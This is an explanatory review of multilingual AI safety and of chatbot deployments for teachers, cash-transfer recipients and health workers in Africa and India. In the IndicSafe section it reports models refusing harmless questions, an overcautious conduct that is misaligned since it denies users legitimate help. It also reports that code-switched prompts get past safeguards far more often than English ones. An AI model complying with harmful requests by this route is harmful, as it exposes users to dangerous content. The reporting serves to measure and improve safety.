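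Averages also don't show how consistently a model behaves. Zhang and colleagues found that models gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers to the same request more often in low-resource languages than in English. A developer who tests each Swahili request only once could therefore miss an unsafe answer that a user gets on the next try.

Developers' own results are encouraging for the languages they cover. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *Section 8*, a summary of part of that document by someone outside the company, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84 per cent of harmful requests, with minimal differences between the seven languages tested: English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The result therefore covers Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, but no African language from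 south of the Sahara.

In September, however, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors did. The model handled such requests better with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website. A charity that builds a chatbot on the model has to write its own instructions and check that they work in its users' language.

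### When a model refuses a harmless question

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models, none newer than 2025, on 500 prompts that native speakers had translated into 12 South Asian languages. Most of the prompts dealt with subjects such as caste, religion, politics and false health claims. The other 125 were harmless questions, included because a model that refused everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests.

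Across the models, between 4 and 9 per cent of replies to harmless questions were refusals. A small 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had the highest rate, refusing 61.6 per cent of harmless questions in Punjabi. Its frequent refusals did not make it safe, since it gave unsafe answers to 45.5 per cent of all prompts across the 12 languages. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers to only 1 per cent and refused 12 per cent. A model can often respond safely to a prejudiced question by explaining what is wrong with it, which is more useful than refusing to answer.

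Grok did best in this test and worst in the one by Zhang and colleagues, but the two tests used different versions of Grok. The prompts also differed. Many of the South Asian prompts express a prejudice or a false belief instead of asking for help with a crime.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri emphasise that a model's replies to the same prompt got the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. This standard is very strict, because there were four possible labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous) and a single different label counts as disagreement. If the reply in each language independently had an 84 per cent chance of getting the model's usual label for that prompt, all 12 would match only about 12 per cent of the time. The automatic judge agreed only moderately well with human annotators, and its mistakes would also reduce the number of matches.

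The results were less consistent in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, where more replies were refusals or ambiguous. Part of the reason may be that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri limited every reply to 200 tokens and told the human annotators to label incomplete replies as ambiguous. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 200 tokens of Hindi convey about as much as 100 English words, while 200 tokens of Odia convey only about as much as 33. The limit may have cut off some Odia replies before they reached the main point.

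The leading models now refuse very few harmless requests overall. *Section 8* reports a rate of 0.06 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, down from 0.71 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither figure shows how often a speaker of Odia or Hausa would be refused.

### Corrections that stay in English

Safety also depends on factual accuracy. A model that recommends an outdated treatment can do harm even if its answer sounds careful. A developer who learns of the mistake will want to correct it in every language at once.

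One way to correct a model is knowledge editing, which changes a small number of its parameters to change its answer about a particular fact. Banerjee and colleagues summarise their earlier study of two editing methods in eight languages, in which corrections made in English often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. The models could become more accurate in English and still give inconsistent answers in the other languages. Merging models to balance their abilities reduced the problem but did not remove it.

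Suppose India's health ministry withdraws a medicine and a developer edits the model in English to reflect this. An English speaker would learn of the change, but a Tamil speaker might still get the old advice. A test in English would show that the correction had worked and miss the error in Tamil.

Knowledge editing is mainly a research technique. Companies more often update a model by training it further or by giving it current documents to draw on, and the study tested neither method. An organisation can check its chatbot by asking about a changed fact in each language it serves.

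### Mixed languages and automatic moderation

Many people mix languages when they write, like the Indian professionals who sent ChatGPT prompts in Hinglish. This code-switching seems to weaken safeguards even when both languages are widely spoken. Banerjee and colleagues report that models complied with about 9 per cent of harmful requests in English and about 69 per cent in mixed language. In some Hindi and Arabic cases the rate exceeded 90 per cent. The problem also appeared in messages that users had written naturally, so it isn't limited to deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

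The researchers found that models gave less weight to the words that signal harm when languages were mixed. Correcting this recovered about 80 per cent of the lost safety, which would bring the 69 per cent down to about 21 per cent.

Social media companies face a related problem when they use AI to find hate speech. *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* (Olofsson, 2025), an opinion article, cites research from Nigeria which found that common hate-speech detectors perform far below their published scores on political posts. These posts often mix languages or use Nigerian Pidgin. A detector that misreads them can leave incitement online and remove lawful political speech.

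Olofsson also cites an investigation before Kenya's 2022 elections, in which Facebook approved advertisements containing hate speech in Swahili. Facebook approved such advertisements in English too, and the investigators did not establish why its checks failed. The case is therefore poor evidence that language was the cause.

Errors like these matter legally because at least 22 countries require platforms to moderate content automatically, according to Lucas and colleagues. But only 18 of the 207 AI safety studies they reviewed meaningfully tested low-resource languages.

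Chatbot companies also use classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies for dangerous material. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer in Hausa, the model may have failed to refuse, the classifier may have failed to block the reply, or both may have failed. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it is still unclear why safety is weaker outside English, and advises developers to test the model and the finished product separately. Better model training would not fix a classifier that doesn't work in Hausa. A model that runs on a phone without a connection may have no separate classifier.

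The Forum's brief mainly concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which most tests exist only in English. It recommends publishing results by language instead of as a single score, and checking automatic judges separately in each language. Because nobody can fully test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages, it suggests complete tests for high-priority languages, basic tests for others and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. Developers would choose the first group partly by how many speakers and how much data each language has, so Hausa might qualify for fuller testing, while Twi would more likely get the minimum.

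## Chatbots on WhatsApp and SMS in Sierra Leone and Rwanda

Teachers in Sierra Leone have few resources and slow, expensive internet connections, and a chatbot on WhatsApp suited many of them better than the web. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines 40,350 questions from 469 teachers over 17 months. An average web page used 3,107 times as much data as a chatbot reply, and the reply cost 98 per cent less, including the cost of running the model. In a late-2025 trial in Sierra Leone, lessons with Google's Gemini raised mathematics scores. The evidence from rural Rwanda is more mixed. People there asked a chatbot about subjects ranging from livestock to marriage, but it handled Kinyarwanda, voice notes and questions about village life poorly, and nobody has yet measured whether it left them better off.

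### A chatbot that looks like a WhatsApp contact

The teachers' chatbot, theTeacher.AI, appears on a phone as an ordinary WhatsApp contact. When a teacher sends a question, a server forwards it to an OpenAI model with instructions to act as an education assistant, use short and simple language, and assume that the classroom has few resources. The server then sends the model's answer back to the teacher. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

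Teachers received between one and several hours of training. The study covers the 469 teachers, out of 529 with a known training date, who sent at least one question after the day they were trained. Half of them asked about three questions a month or fewer, while the busiest tenth asked at least 21. About 70 per cent were active in their first month and roughly 25 per cent in their 17th. In a survey of one group of teachers, a similar share, 25 per cent, searched the web for help with teaching at least once a month, although 91 per cent used WhatsApp every day. Forty per cent also said they had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot, so the logs undercount the people it reached.

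Most conversations (69 per cent) asked for a fact or an explanation, which a search engine can also provide. Björkegren and colleagues searched for a sample of the questions on Google's Sierra Leonean site, using a browser that imitated a cheap phone in Freetown. For 74 per cent of the questions, at least one of the top five results contained most of the main ideas in the chatbot's reply, as judged by a language model. The information was usually on the web already, but in a form suited to a large screen and a fast connection. The average web text was 3,311 words long, compared with 156 for a reply. Some of the best local material came from Sierra Leone's education ministry, but 92 per cent of the ministry's results were PDF files laid out for printing, a few over 100 pages long.

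Only 2.2 per cent of all results had an address ending in .sl, Sierra Leone's domain. This figure probably understates local content, because a Sierra Leonean organisation can also use a .com or .org address, which the study counted as American.

### What a web page and a chatbot reply cost

The cost comparison takes four steps:

1. **The data for a web page.** An average page took 2,499 kilobytes to load, including images, advertisements and code. A thousand pages come to 2.38 gigabytes, which cost $2.41 at the study's price of $1.01 per gigabyte.
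2. **The data for a reply.** The text of an average reply took 0.80 kilobytes. The data for a thousand replies costs less than a tenth of a cent.
3. **The computing.** The organisation behind the chatbot pays OpenAI for every token in the question and the added instructions, and at a higher rate for every token in the reply. At 2024 prices, this brought the total to $0.30 per thousand replies.
4. **The comparison.** The 2024 total is 87 per cent below the cost of the web pages. The December 2025 version of the study raises the saving to 98 per cent, which implies a cost of about $0.05 per thousand replies if the web pages still cost $2.41.

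The saving is recent. A thousand replies would have cost $30.70 in early 2022. In 2023 they would have cost $2.38, almost the same as the web pages. Data prices contributed little to the drop, because computing makes up nearly all the cost of a reply.

Computing is now so cheap that other costs matter more. At $0.05 per thousand, answering all 40,350 questions would cost about $2. The calculation leaves out the server, the staff and the hours of training, any of which would cost far more. It also combines costs paid by different parties. A teacher pays for the data to load a web page, while the organisation pays for the computing behind a reply. The teacher therefore saves almost the whole cost of the page, but only while somebody else funds the chatbot.

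Chatbot replies would still cost less than the web pages even in African languages that need more tokens than English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Amharic takes about 5.8 times as many tokens as English for the same meaning. If the whole exchange took 5.8 times as many tokens, a thousand replies would cost about $0.28, 88 per cent less than the web pages.

The figure of 3,107 is less certain than the cost saving. Björkegren and colleagues measured everything a browser downloaded for a web page, but counted only the text of a reply, not the data an app adds to encrypt and deliver it. In OpenAI's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026), a recorded conversation, Björkegren said that a reply used "a few kilobytes" and that the chatbot was over 700 times as data-efficient as a web page. That ratio implies about 3.5 kilobytes per reply. At that size, the data for a thousand replies would still cost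 well under a cent.

Both ratios compare one reply with one complete page. A user may find the answer in Google's list of results without loading a page, or may load several pages to compare them. The study does not count the data used by that list or by any follow-up questions.

### Blinded ratings of the answers

To compare the quality of the chatbot's answers with that of Google's search results, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers from around the world through Prolific, a website for survey participants. Each teacher rated answers to ten questions, drawn from a random sample of 100. An answer was either the chatbot's reply or the main text of one of Google's top five results, and the teachers did not know which they were reading.

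On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot's replies higher than the web texts by 1.23 points for relevance, 1.12 for helpfulness and 0.6 for correctness. They found inaccurate information in 10 per cent of the replies and 31 per cent of the web texts.

The web results scored badly on accuracy partly because the raters marked some texts down for missing the question. A search for "effect", for example, returned a page about "affect". The test also used one of the top five results at random, whereas a person searching would look for the best one and might check it against another. The test therefore shows that a chatbot reply beats a typical search result, but it is weaker evidence that the reply beats a careful search. A careful search can take a long time on a slow connection, so the comparison is still relevant to these teachers.

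The raters could miss mistakes too. The researchers confirmed at least three invented or false statements among the 100 chatbot replies. In one, the chatbot claimed that English has no two-letter words and then listed some. The raters did not necessarily know Sierra Leone. To protect confidentiality, the researchers also replaced three questions that named local people, places or organisations, which are the kind of questions a model is likely to answer worst.

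The results apply most directly to people like these teachers. The chatbot worked in English, which 95 per cent of the surveyed teachers called a main language at home. The teachers had been trained to ask it questions, which they typed. They are also used to judging information before they teach it. During early pilots, some teachers struggled to write questions that the chatbot could answer usefully. Two of the study's authors work at Fab Inc., the company that built the chatbot. The study did not test whether pupils learned more.

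### Gemini in mathematics lessons

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) did test learning, though with a different tool. The trial included 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons.

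In the Gemini lessons, the teacher introduced a topic, pupils worked on it in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Gemini ran in a mode called Guided Learning, which uses questions to lead a pupil towards the answer. Only 2.1 per cent of its messages gave a solution outright. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that pupils asked for solutions less often over the trial, with the share of such questions falling from 25 to 10 per cent.

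Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. An independent company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

Google and Fab AI describe the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This figure depends as much on how much pupils normally learn in a year as on Gemini's effect. It implies that pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

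Stronger pupils gained most. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation a pupil's first score was above average. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil one below would gain about 0.06, close to nothing. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held pupils back, and they acknowledge that better models alone will not help those who start behind.

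The trial also removed several of the usual obstacles. Each school had a field monitor who charged the devices before lessons and dealt with technical problems. In 2020, only 34 per cent of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had electricity and 8 per cent had internet access. The result is good evidence that Gemini can help where a school has working devices, a connection, a trained teacher and someone to fix faults. It doesn't show how much Gemini itself contributed, as opposed to the tablets, the work in pairs or the extra preparation, because the other classes had none of these.

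### What 832 people in rural Rwanda asked

GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) describes a chatbot pilot in rural Rwanda, where the charity gives people in extreme poverty a single transfer of about $1,000 each. The pilot offered recipients a WhatsApp chatbot that ran on ChatGPT and put few limits on what they could ask. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 people sent it 21,169 messages, voice notes, photographs and menu choices, an average of about 25 each.

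The charity expected recipients to ask about its programme and how to invest the money. They did, but they also asked why a child coughs at night, how to avoid being cheated when buying livestock and what to do about conflict with a spouse. Use peaked in the late morning, in mid-afternoon and at about nine in the evening. Some people valued being able to ask a machine about matters they wanted to keep from their neighbours.

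The pilot had three problems that the Sierra Leonean teachers had mostly not faced. The chatbot's Kinyarwanda was inconsistent, and it handled voice notes slowly and unreliably. It also had much more information about Kigali, the capital, than about the villages where recipients live, and its answers about markets and services got worse the more rural the place was. GiveDirectly has since begun working with Proto, a small company that is trying to improve AI's Kinyarwanda.

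Better translation would not give models local knowledge. Tests such as BLEnD have shown that models' knowledge of everyday life in poorer countries is patchy, but even a model that did well on them would not know which day a particular market meets. In the conversation with OpenAI, Björkegren said that models have improved greatly in languages other than English, but that somebody would have to digitize much more local information before models could use it. Prices and opening hours also need constant updating.

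The charity reports these failures but not how many answers were wrong, how many voice notes failed or how many people gave up as a result. The number who ignored the chatbot is also uncertain, because in one account 832 is the number of people who used it and in another it is the number who were offered it.

### Voice notes

Voice matters more for recipients in rural Rwanda than it did for the teachers, because many recipients find reading and writing difficult. GiveDirectly says many of them use the chatbot mainly through voice notes.

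A spoken question usually goes through speech-recognition software first, and the language model answers the resulting text. If the software transcribes a word wrongly, the model may give a sensible answer to the wrong question. Researchers measure transcription errors with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. A ten-word question with two wrong words has an error rate of 20 per cent. The rate counts every error equally, although getting "not" wrong in "the baby is not drinking" would do more harm than getting "please" wrong.

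Speech recognition is harder in low-resource languages because there are few accurately transcribed recordings to train the software on. Dialect and code-switching also make it harder. Björkegren gives the example of people who switch into French to talk about a medical condition, which could cause errors in software designed for one language. Most of the American dialect speakers whom Liang and Wassink surveyed repeated themselves when recognition failed. On WhatsApp, repeating a message means recording and uploading a new voice note.

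GiveDirectly publishes no error rates for Kinyarwanda, so it isn't clear whether speech recognition, the language model or the connection caused most of the problems. An organisation could find out by having Kinyarwanda speakers transcribe a few hundred real voice notes and comparing the transcripts with the software's. Recordings of people reading aloud in a quiet room would be a poor substitute for notes that farmers record outdoors.

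Voice also makes the chatbot more expensive to run. In mid-2026, OpenAI charged $0.003 to $0.006 per minute for its standard transcription models. Transcribing a thousand one-minute voice notes would cost $3 to $6, at least 60 times the estimated $0.05 for a thousand text replies and more than the $2.41 for loading a thousand web pages. Transcribing a thousand 20-second notes would cost $1 to $2, so the chatbot would still be cheaper than the web, but by much less than 98 per cent. Reading the answers aloud would cost extra. The people who most need voice therefore cost more to serve, and they currently get a worse service.

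### Critics' questions and GiveDirectly's replies

GiveDirectly invited criticism of the pilot on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing the most good with limited money. Readers of *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* (GiveDirectly, 2026) asked what the pilot had tested. The charity replied that this phase measured only whether people could use the chatbot and what they used it for. It is now comparing different instructions for the model, and will then compare people who receive cash with people who receive both cash and the chatbot. It has promised not to expand the service unless the chatbot measurably improves people's economic situation.

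Nick Laing, one of the readers, worried about business advice. He asked one of Anthropic's Claude models a recipient's question about which business makes quick profits, and it suggested poultry farming. He wrote that this could be reasonable, but that a family could lose its money if the birds lacked disease treatment, housing and protection from theft. The charity replied that it had tested such questions before launch and that the chatbot refers dangerous ones to a call centre. Referral is a sensible precaution for questions about self-harm or abuse, but it is less clear that a filter would catch ordinary bad advice, because a question about poultry farming does not look dangerous.

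Laing also questioned how freely people can consent when they have little education and the same organisation is giving them money. GiveDirectly said it explains the monitoring when people enrol and removes names before analysis. It also tells recipients that their payments do not depend on using the chatbot. It acknowledges a tension, because people value the chatbot as a private place to think, but GiveDirectly's staff may read what they write. If staff could not read the messages, it would be harder to notice somebody in danger.

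Another reader asked why recipients did not use a free commercial chatbot. The charity replied that many had no smartphone before the pilot and that free services offer little support for voice notes in Kinyarwanda. The pilot had therefore removed one of the biggest obstacles that other rural Rwandans face, the lack of a smartphone.

David T., a fourth commenter, asked whether people would rather have the money it would take to improve the chatbot, and suggested that staff in a Rwandan call centre might answer many of the same questions cheaply. GiveDirectly pointed to positive feedback, including from people who wished they had had the chatbot earlier, and expects adding users to cost very little. But praise from people who have just received $1,000 from the same charity is weak evidence. The planned comparison of cash alone with cash plus the chatbot would show whether the chatbot adds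 anything, but answering David T.'s question would require a third group that received extra cash equal to the chatbot's cost per person.

### When the connection drops halfway through an answer

A chatbot's website usually keeps a connection open and displays the answer as the model generates it. If the signal drops partway through, the user may see only part of the answer or an error message and have to ask again. The provider may already have generated and charged for the missing text.

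WhatsApp can deliver a chatbot's answer without a continuous connection to the phone. The phone sends the question when it has a signal. The chatbot's server then gets the complete answer from the model over its own fast connection and passes it to WhatsApp, which stores it until the phone is back online. If the phone loses its signal in the meantime, the answer arrives late but complete. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), an early description of theTeacher.AI, says the chatbot was put on WhatsApp partly because a website needs a more persistent connection and a separate app would need downloading. In *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs*, Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues (2026) chose WhatsApp for a pilot with teachers in Cameroon because websites and online forms can exclude people who mostly use their phones for messaging.

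Short messages also get through a weak connection more easily. At 100 kilobits per second, the average web page in the teacher study would take more than three minutes to load, while the text of a reply would take less than a tenth of a second. Of the teachers surveyed, 65 per cent said they preferred the chatbot to search partly because it worked better on their internet connection.

An urgent answer can still arrive too late when messages are stored until the signal returns. A mother who asks about her child's fever as the signal fails may not read the reply until the next morning. A chatbot that handles health questions could reduce the danger by immediately sending an automatic message with the clinic's telephone number, but that message also needs a signal.

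### AfriGPT, a chatbot by text message

Africell, a mobile operator in Sierra Leone, The Gambia and other African countries, offers AfriGPT, a subscription that connects customers to ChatGPT by SMS. Unlike WhatsApp, which requires some internet access and a phone that can run it, AfriGPT works on a basic phone with a 2G signal, which is enough for calls and texts.

AfriGPT costs $0.03 for a day or $0.44 for a month of unlimited messages, according to *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything* by Levine, an Oxford economist who is studying it in partnership with the operator. A flat price matters because text messages are expensive for how little information they carry. *Network Tariff* (2026), from Sierra Leone's telecoms regulator, NatCA, lists a text between Africell customers at 0.09 leones and sets a minimum data price of 20 leones per gigabyte. At that minimum,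 the price of one text buys about 4.6 megabytes of data, enough to load nearly two average web pages.

AfriGPT isn't a cheap way to get answers for somebody who already has a smartphone and a 3G signal. Its monthly price would buy about 450 megabytes at the data price in the teacher study, enough for more than 100,000 chatbot replies. Its advantage is that people can use it without buying a smartphone and in places without mobile internet.

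Levine believes money is still the main constraint on its users. Many buy a single day of access every few months and use it heavily, which suggests that they ration it, though they might also need it only occasionally, for example before an exam. He expects them to ask more questions about farming and school than ChatGPT's usual users do, fewer about office work, and similar ones about personal life, but these are hypotheses his research will test. There is no published evidence yet on whether the answers are accurate or helpful.

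SMS also makes the chatbot much less capable. Each question and answer has to fit in 160 characters, but an average reply to the Sierra Leonean teachers would fill about six text messages. The limit falls to 70 characters in a script such as Amharic's, because phones use an encoding that takes more space per character. A mother can describe her child's fever in 160 characters, but a reply of that length has little room for the danger signs, what to do on the way to the clinic and any uncertainty about the advice.

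AfriGPT also has no memory of earlier messages. If the mother follows up with "What if she vomits?", the model has no record that "she" is a feverish two-year-old. The users with the least chatbot practice therefore have to describe the whole situation precisely in every message. A service could store earlier messages and send them to the model with each new one, though Levine thinks longer conversations with memory will be technically difficult over 2G.

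### Who controls the channel

A chatbot on WhatsApp depends on Meta, which also has its own chatbot. Meta owns the business interface that organisations use to connect their services to WhatsApp, and it sets the terms for using it.

On 15 October 2025, Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from that WhatsApp interface, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* reports that the ban took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant with access. In March, Meta let the others back in for a fee, but the Commission considered this equivalent to the ban. In June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access on the terms that applied before October 2025 until its competition investigation ends.

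That order may do little for services in Africa. Thurrott's *EU Commission Orders Meta to Restore Free Access to Rival AI Chatbots* explains that the order is based on WhatsApp's dominance in the European Economic Area. An organisation in Freetown or Kigali therefore has no clear right to the same terms.

Much then depends on what Meta counts as a general-purpose assistant. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* describes the restriction as applying to AI providers whose primary service on WhatsApp is AI. That would seem to allow a bank or clinic to answer its customers with a chatbot, but not a start-up to sell a Hausa assistant that answers any question. TheTeacher.AI is harder to classify because it answers only questions about education but offers nothing except AI. GiveDirectly is also a hard case because its main service is cash but its chatbot would answer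 almost anything. The Rwandan pilot kept running for about three months after the rule took effect, though that doesn't show that Meta had approved it or would approve a larger version.

An organisation could reduce the risk by limiting its chatbot to one subject, but users would then lose the freedom to ask about whatever was troubling them, which recipients in Rwanda seemed to value. It could also move to SMS, which Meta does not control, but a mobile operator would then set the price and control the connection, and answers would have to fit in 160 characters.

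## Clinical advice from language models in Rwanda, Kenya and India

Language models can write better answers to health workers' questions than local clinicians, but there is little evidence yet that patients end up healthier. In Rwanda, senior doctors gave the two best models about 4.5 out of 5, well above local doctors and nurses. In Kenya, a trial with more than 9,000 patients tested an AI adviser in live consultations and found no clear effect on how often treatment failed. In India, a WhatsApp chatbot gave village health workers mostly accurate answers, but the nurses who were supposed to answer the questions it couldn't handle seldom did.

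### 5,609 questions from Rwandan health workers

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who have narrow training and provide much of the first-line care in villages. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 of them to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Each recording had to give the patient's symptoms and history, what the health worker had done and what she wanted to know. Nurses checked whether each of the 7,143 recordings was complete and audible and rejected 1,534, leaving 5,609.

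Local general practitioners and senior nurses wrote answers, as did five models. Six senior doctors then rated the answers to a random sample of 506 questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including medical accuracy, missing information, clarity, fit with conditions in Rwanda, and the likelihood and severity of any harm.

Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.49 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.48. Both beat the clinicians on every measure. Gemini's lead over the general practitioners averaged 0.83 points and ranged from 0.38 to 1.10.

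One health worker asked how to help a 52-year-old woman who had begun speaking loudly during a discussion to commemorate the 1994 genocide. A clinician replied in about 75 words that the woman might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini wrote more than 500 words. It suggested a breathing exercise, warned against asking about the genocide directly and listed services that might help. The exercise would be useful immediately, but the health worker would have to find it in the message while looking after the woman.

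The raters seem to have preferred long, well-organised answers. The general practitioners averaged 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. They received a flat fee per answer, which gave them little reason to write more. A clinician on the telephone could also have asked about the woman before advising, but the study allowed only one question and one answer. The results show that the models wrote fuller answers than these clinicians, but not that the models know more medicine.

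In Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, an open medical model called Meditron, produced nothing usable. The raters assessed different questions in the two languages, which may account for some of this small drop. Linguists had also corrected every transcript before the models received it. Scores might be much lower with raw voice notes, which caused GiveDirectly's chatbot a lot of trouble in Kinyarwanda.

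The models scored better on average than the clinicians on the likelihood and severity of harm, but Rutunda and colleagues do not report how many answers were harmful. A high average can include a few dangerous answers. If one answer in 100 scored 1 and the others scored 4.6, the average would still be 4.56.

An answer from a model cost about $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, which needed 30 per cent more tokens. The nurses received $3.80 per answer and the general practitioners $5.43, more than 500 times the cost of a model's answer, although these fees were probably higher than normal pay.

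Checking the answers would cost far more than producing them. If each of Rwanda's community health workers asked one question every working day, the models' answers in Kinyarwanda would cost about $66,000 a year. Having doctors check them all would cost over $13 million, even at a tenth of the fee the study paid its raters.

### An adviser inside a Kenyan clinic's records

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records. Clinical officers had to press a button to use the first version, and did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. The second version runs automatically:

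1. The clinical officer fills in the patient's record as usual. Whenever she leaves an important field, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the system sends the record so far to GPT-4o without the patient's name.
2. The system adds instructions that summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines and give examples of serious and minor mistakes.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the officer may ignore. Red opens a warning that she has to acknowledge before she can continue.
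4. The officer decides whether to change anything.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the advice right. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models so that the advice would arrive in time. Because people start to ignore frequent alarms, the team relaxed the threshold for red warnings after early versions gave too many about gaps in patients' histories.

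An early study by Penda and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. When Penda phoned the patients, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

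### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). They randomised officers instead of patients (a cluster-randomised design) because officers who used the tool with some patients would carry what they learned into consultations without it.

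The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a patient returning with the same unresolved problem, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family doctors judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
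|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic saw 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group and 9 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore consistent with anything from 45 per cent lower odds to 8 per cent higher.

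The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. They also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which is a small number relative to the 9,000 patients but not relative to the 196 treatment failures.

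The safety findings are mostly reassuring. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8 per cent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. During the trial, 27 patients were admitted to hospital and six died. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

The study could still have missed rare harms. Even if the tool seriously harmed none of the 4,693 patients, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 1,600. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. Bias is less of a worry here than in the earlier study, because a finding of no clear benefit does not favour either company.

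### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

AI Consult clearly improved the written records. When the panel assessed 2,000 of them, the odds of a more favourable rating were about 70 per cent higher in the AI group for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. These improvements could do little to change the main outcome, because about 98 per cent of patients avoided treatment failure with or without the tool. Fourteen days is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes.

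Officers fully followed 19.5 per cent of the red warnings that the panel reviewed, partly followed 57.3 per cent and ignored the rest. The panel judged the officers' decisions unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases. Since it approved of most of the warnings, the usual problem was probably that officers did too little in response. Prescribing habits may also be hard to change. Among patients with a high fever, 76 per cent in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79 per cent in the other group.

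A clinician's notes leave out anything the clinician failed to notice, so that information is unavailable both to a model that reads the notes and to a doctor who later uses them to judge the quality of care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, addressed this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a plan, read a model's comments and could then revise the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which one the model had influenced.

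After getting the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, and they said that the model helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of visits. But the doctors found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3 per cent, but the health workers also ordered more tests that the doctors thought useless.

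University doctors who had only the written notes saw much more improvement in the revised plans than the doctors who had met the patients did. Abaluck and colleagues asked the university doctors to review the plans for 59 patients, whom the researchers chose because the clinic doctors' ratings were especially bad or had changed a lot. The share of plans in which the university doctors found errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. For the doctors who had met the same patients, it fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

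Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model's advice led to more treatment. The university doctors may have understood the long-term danger better, or the clinic doctors may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. If so, prescribing more treatment would have done that patient little good.

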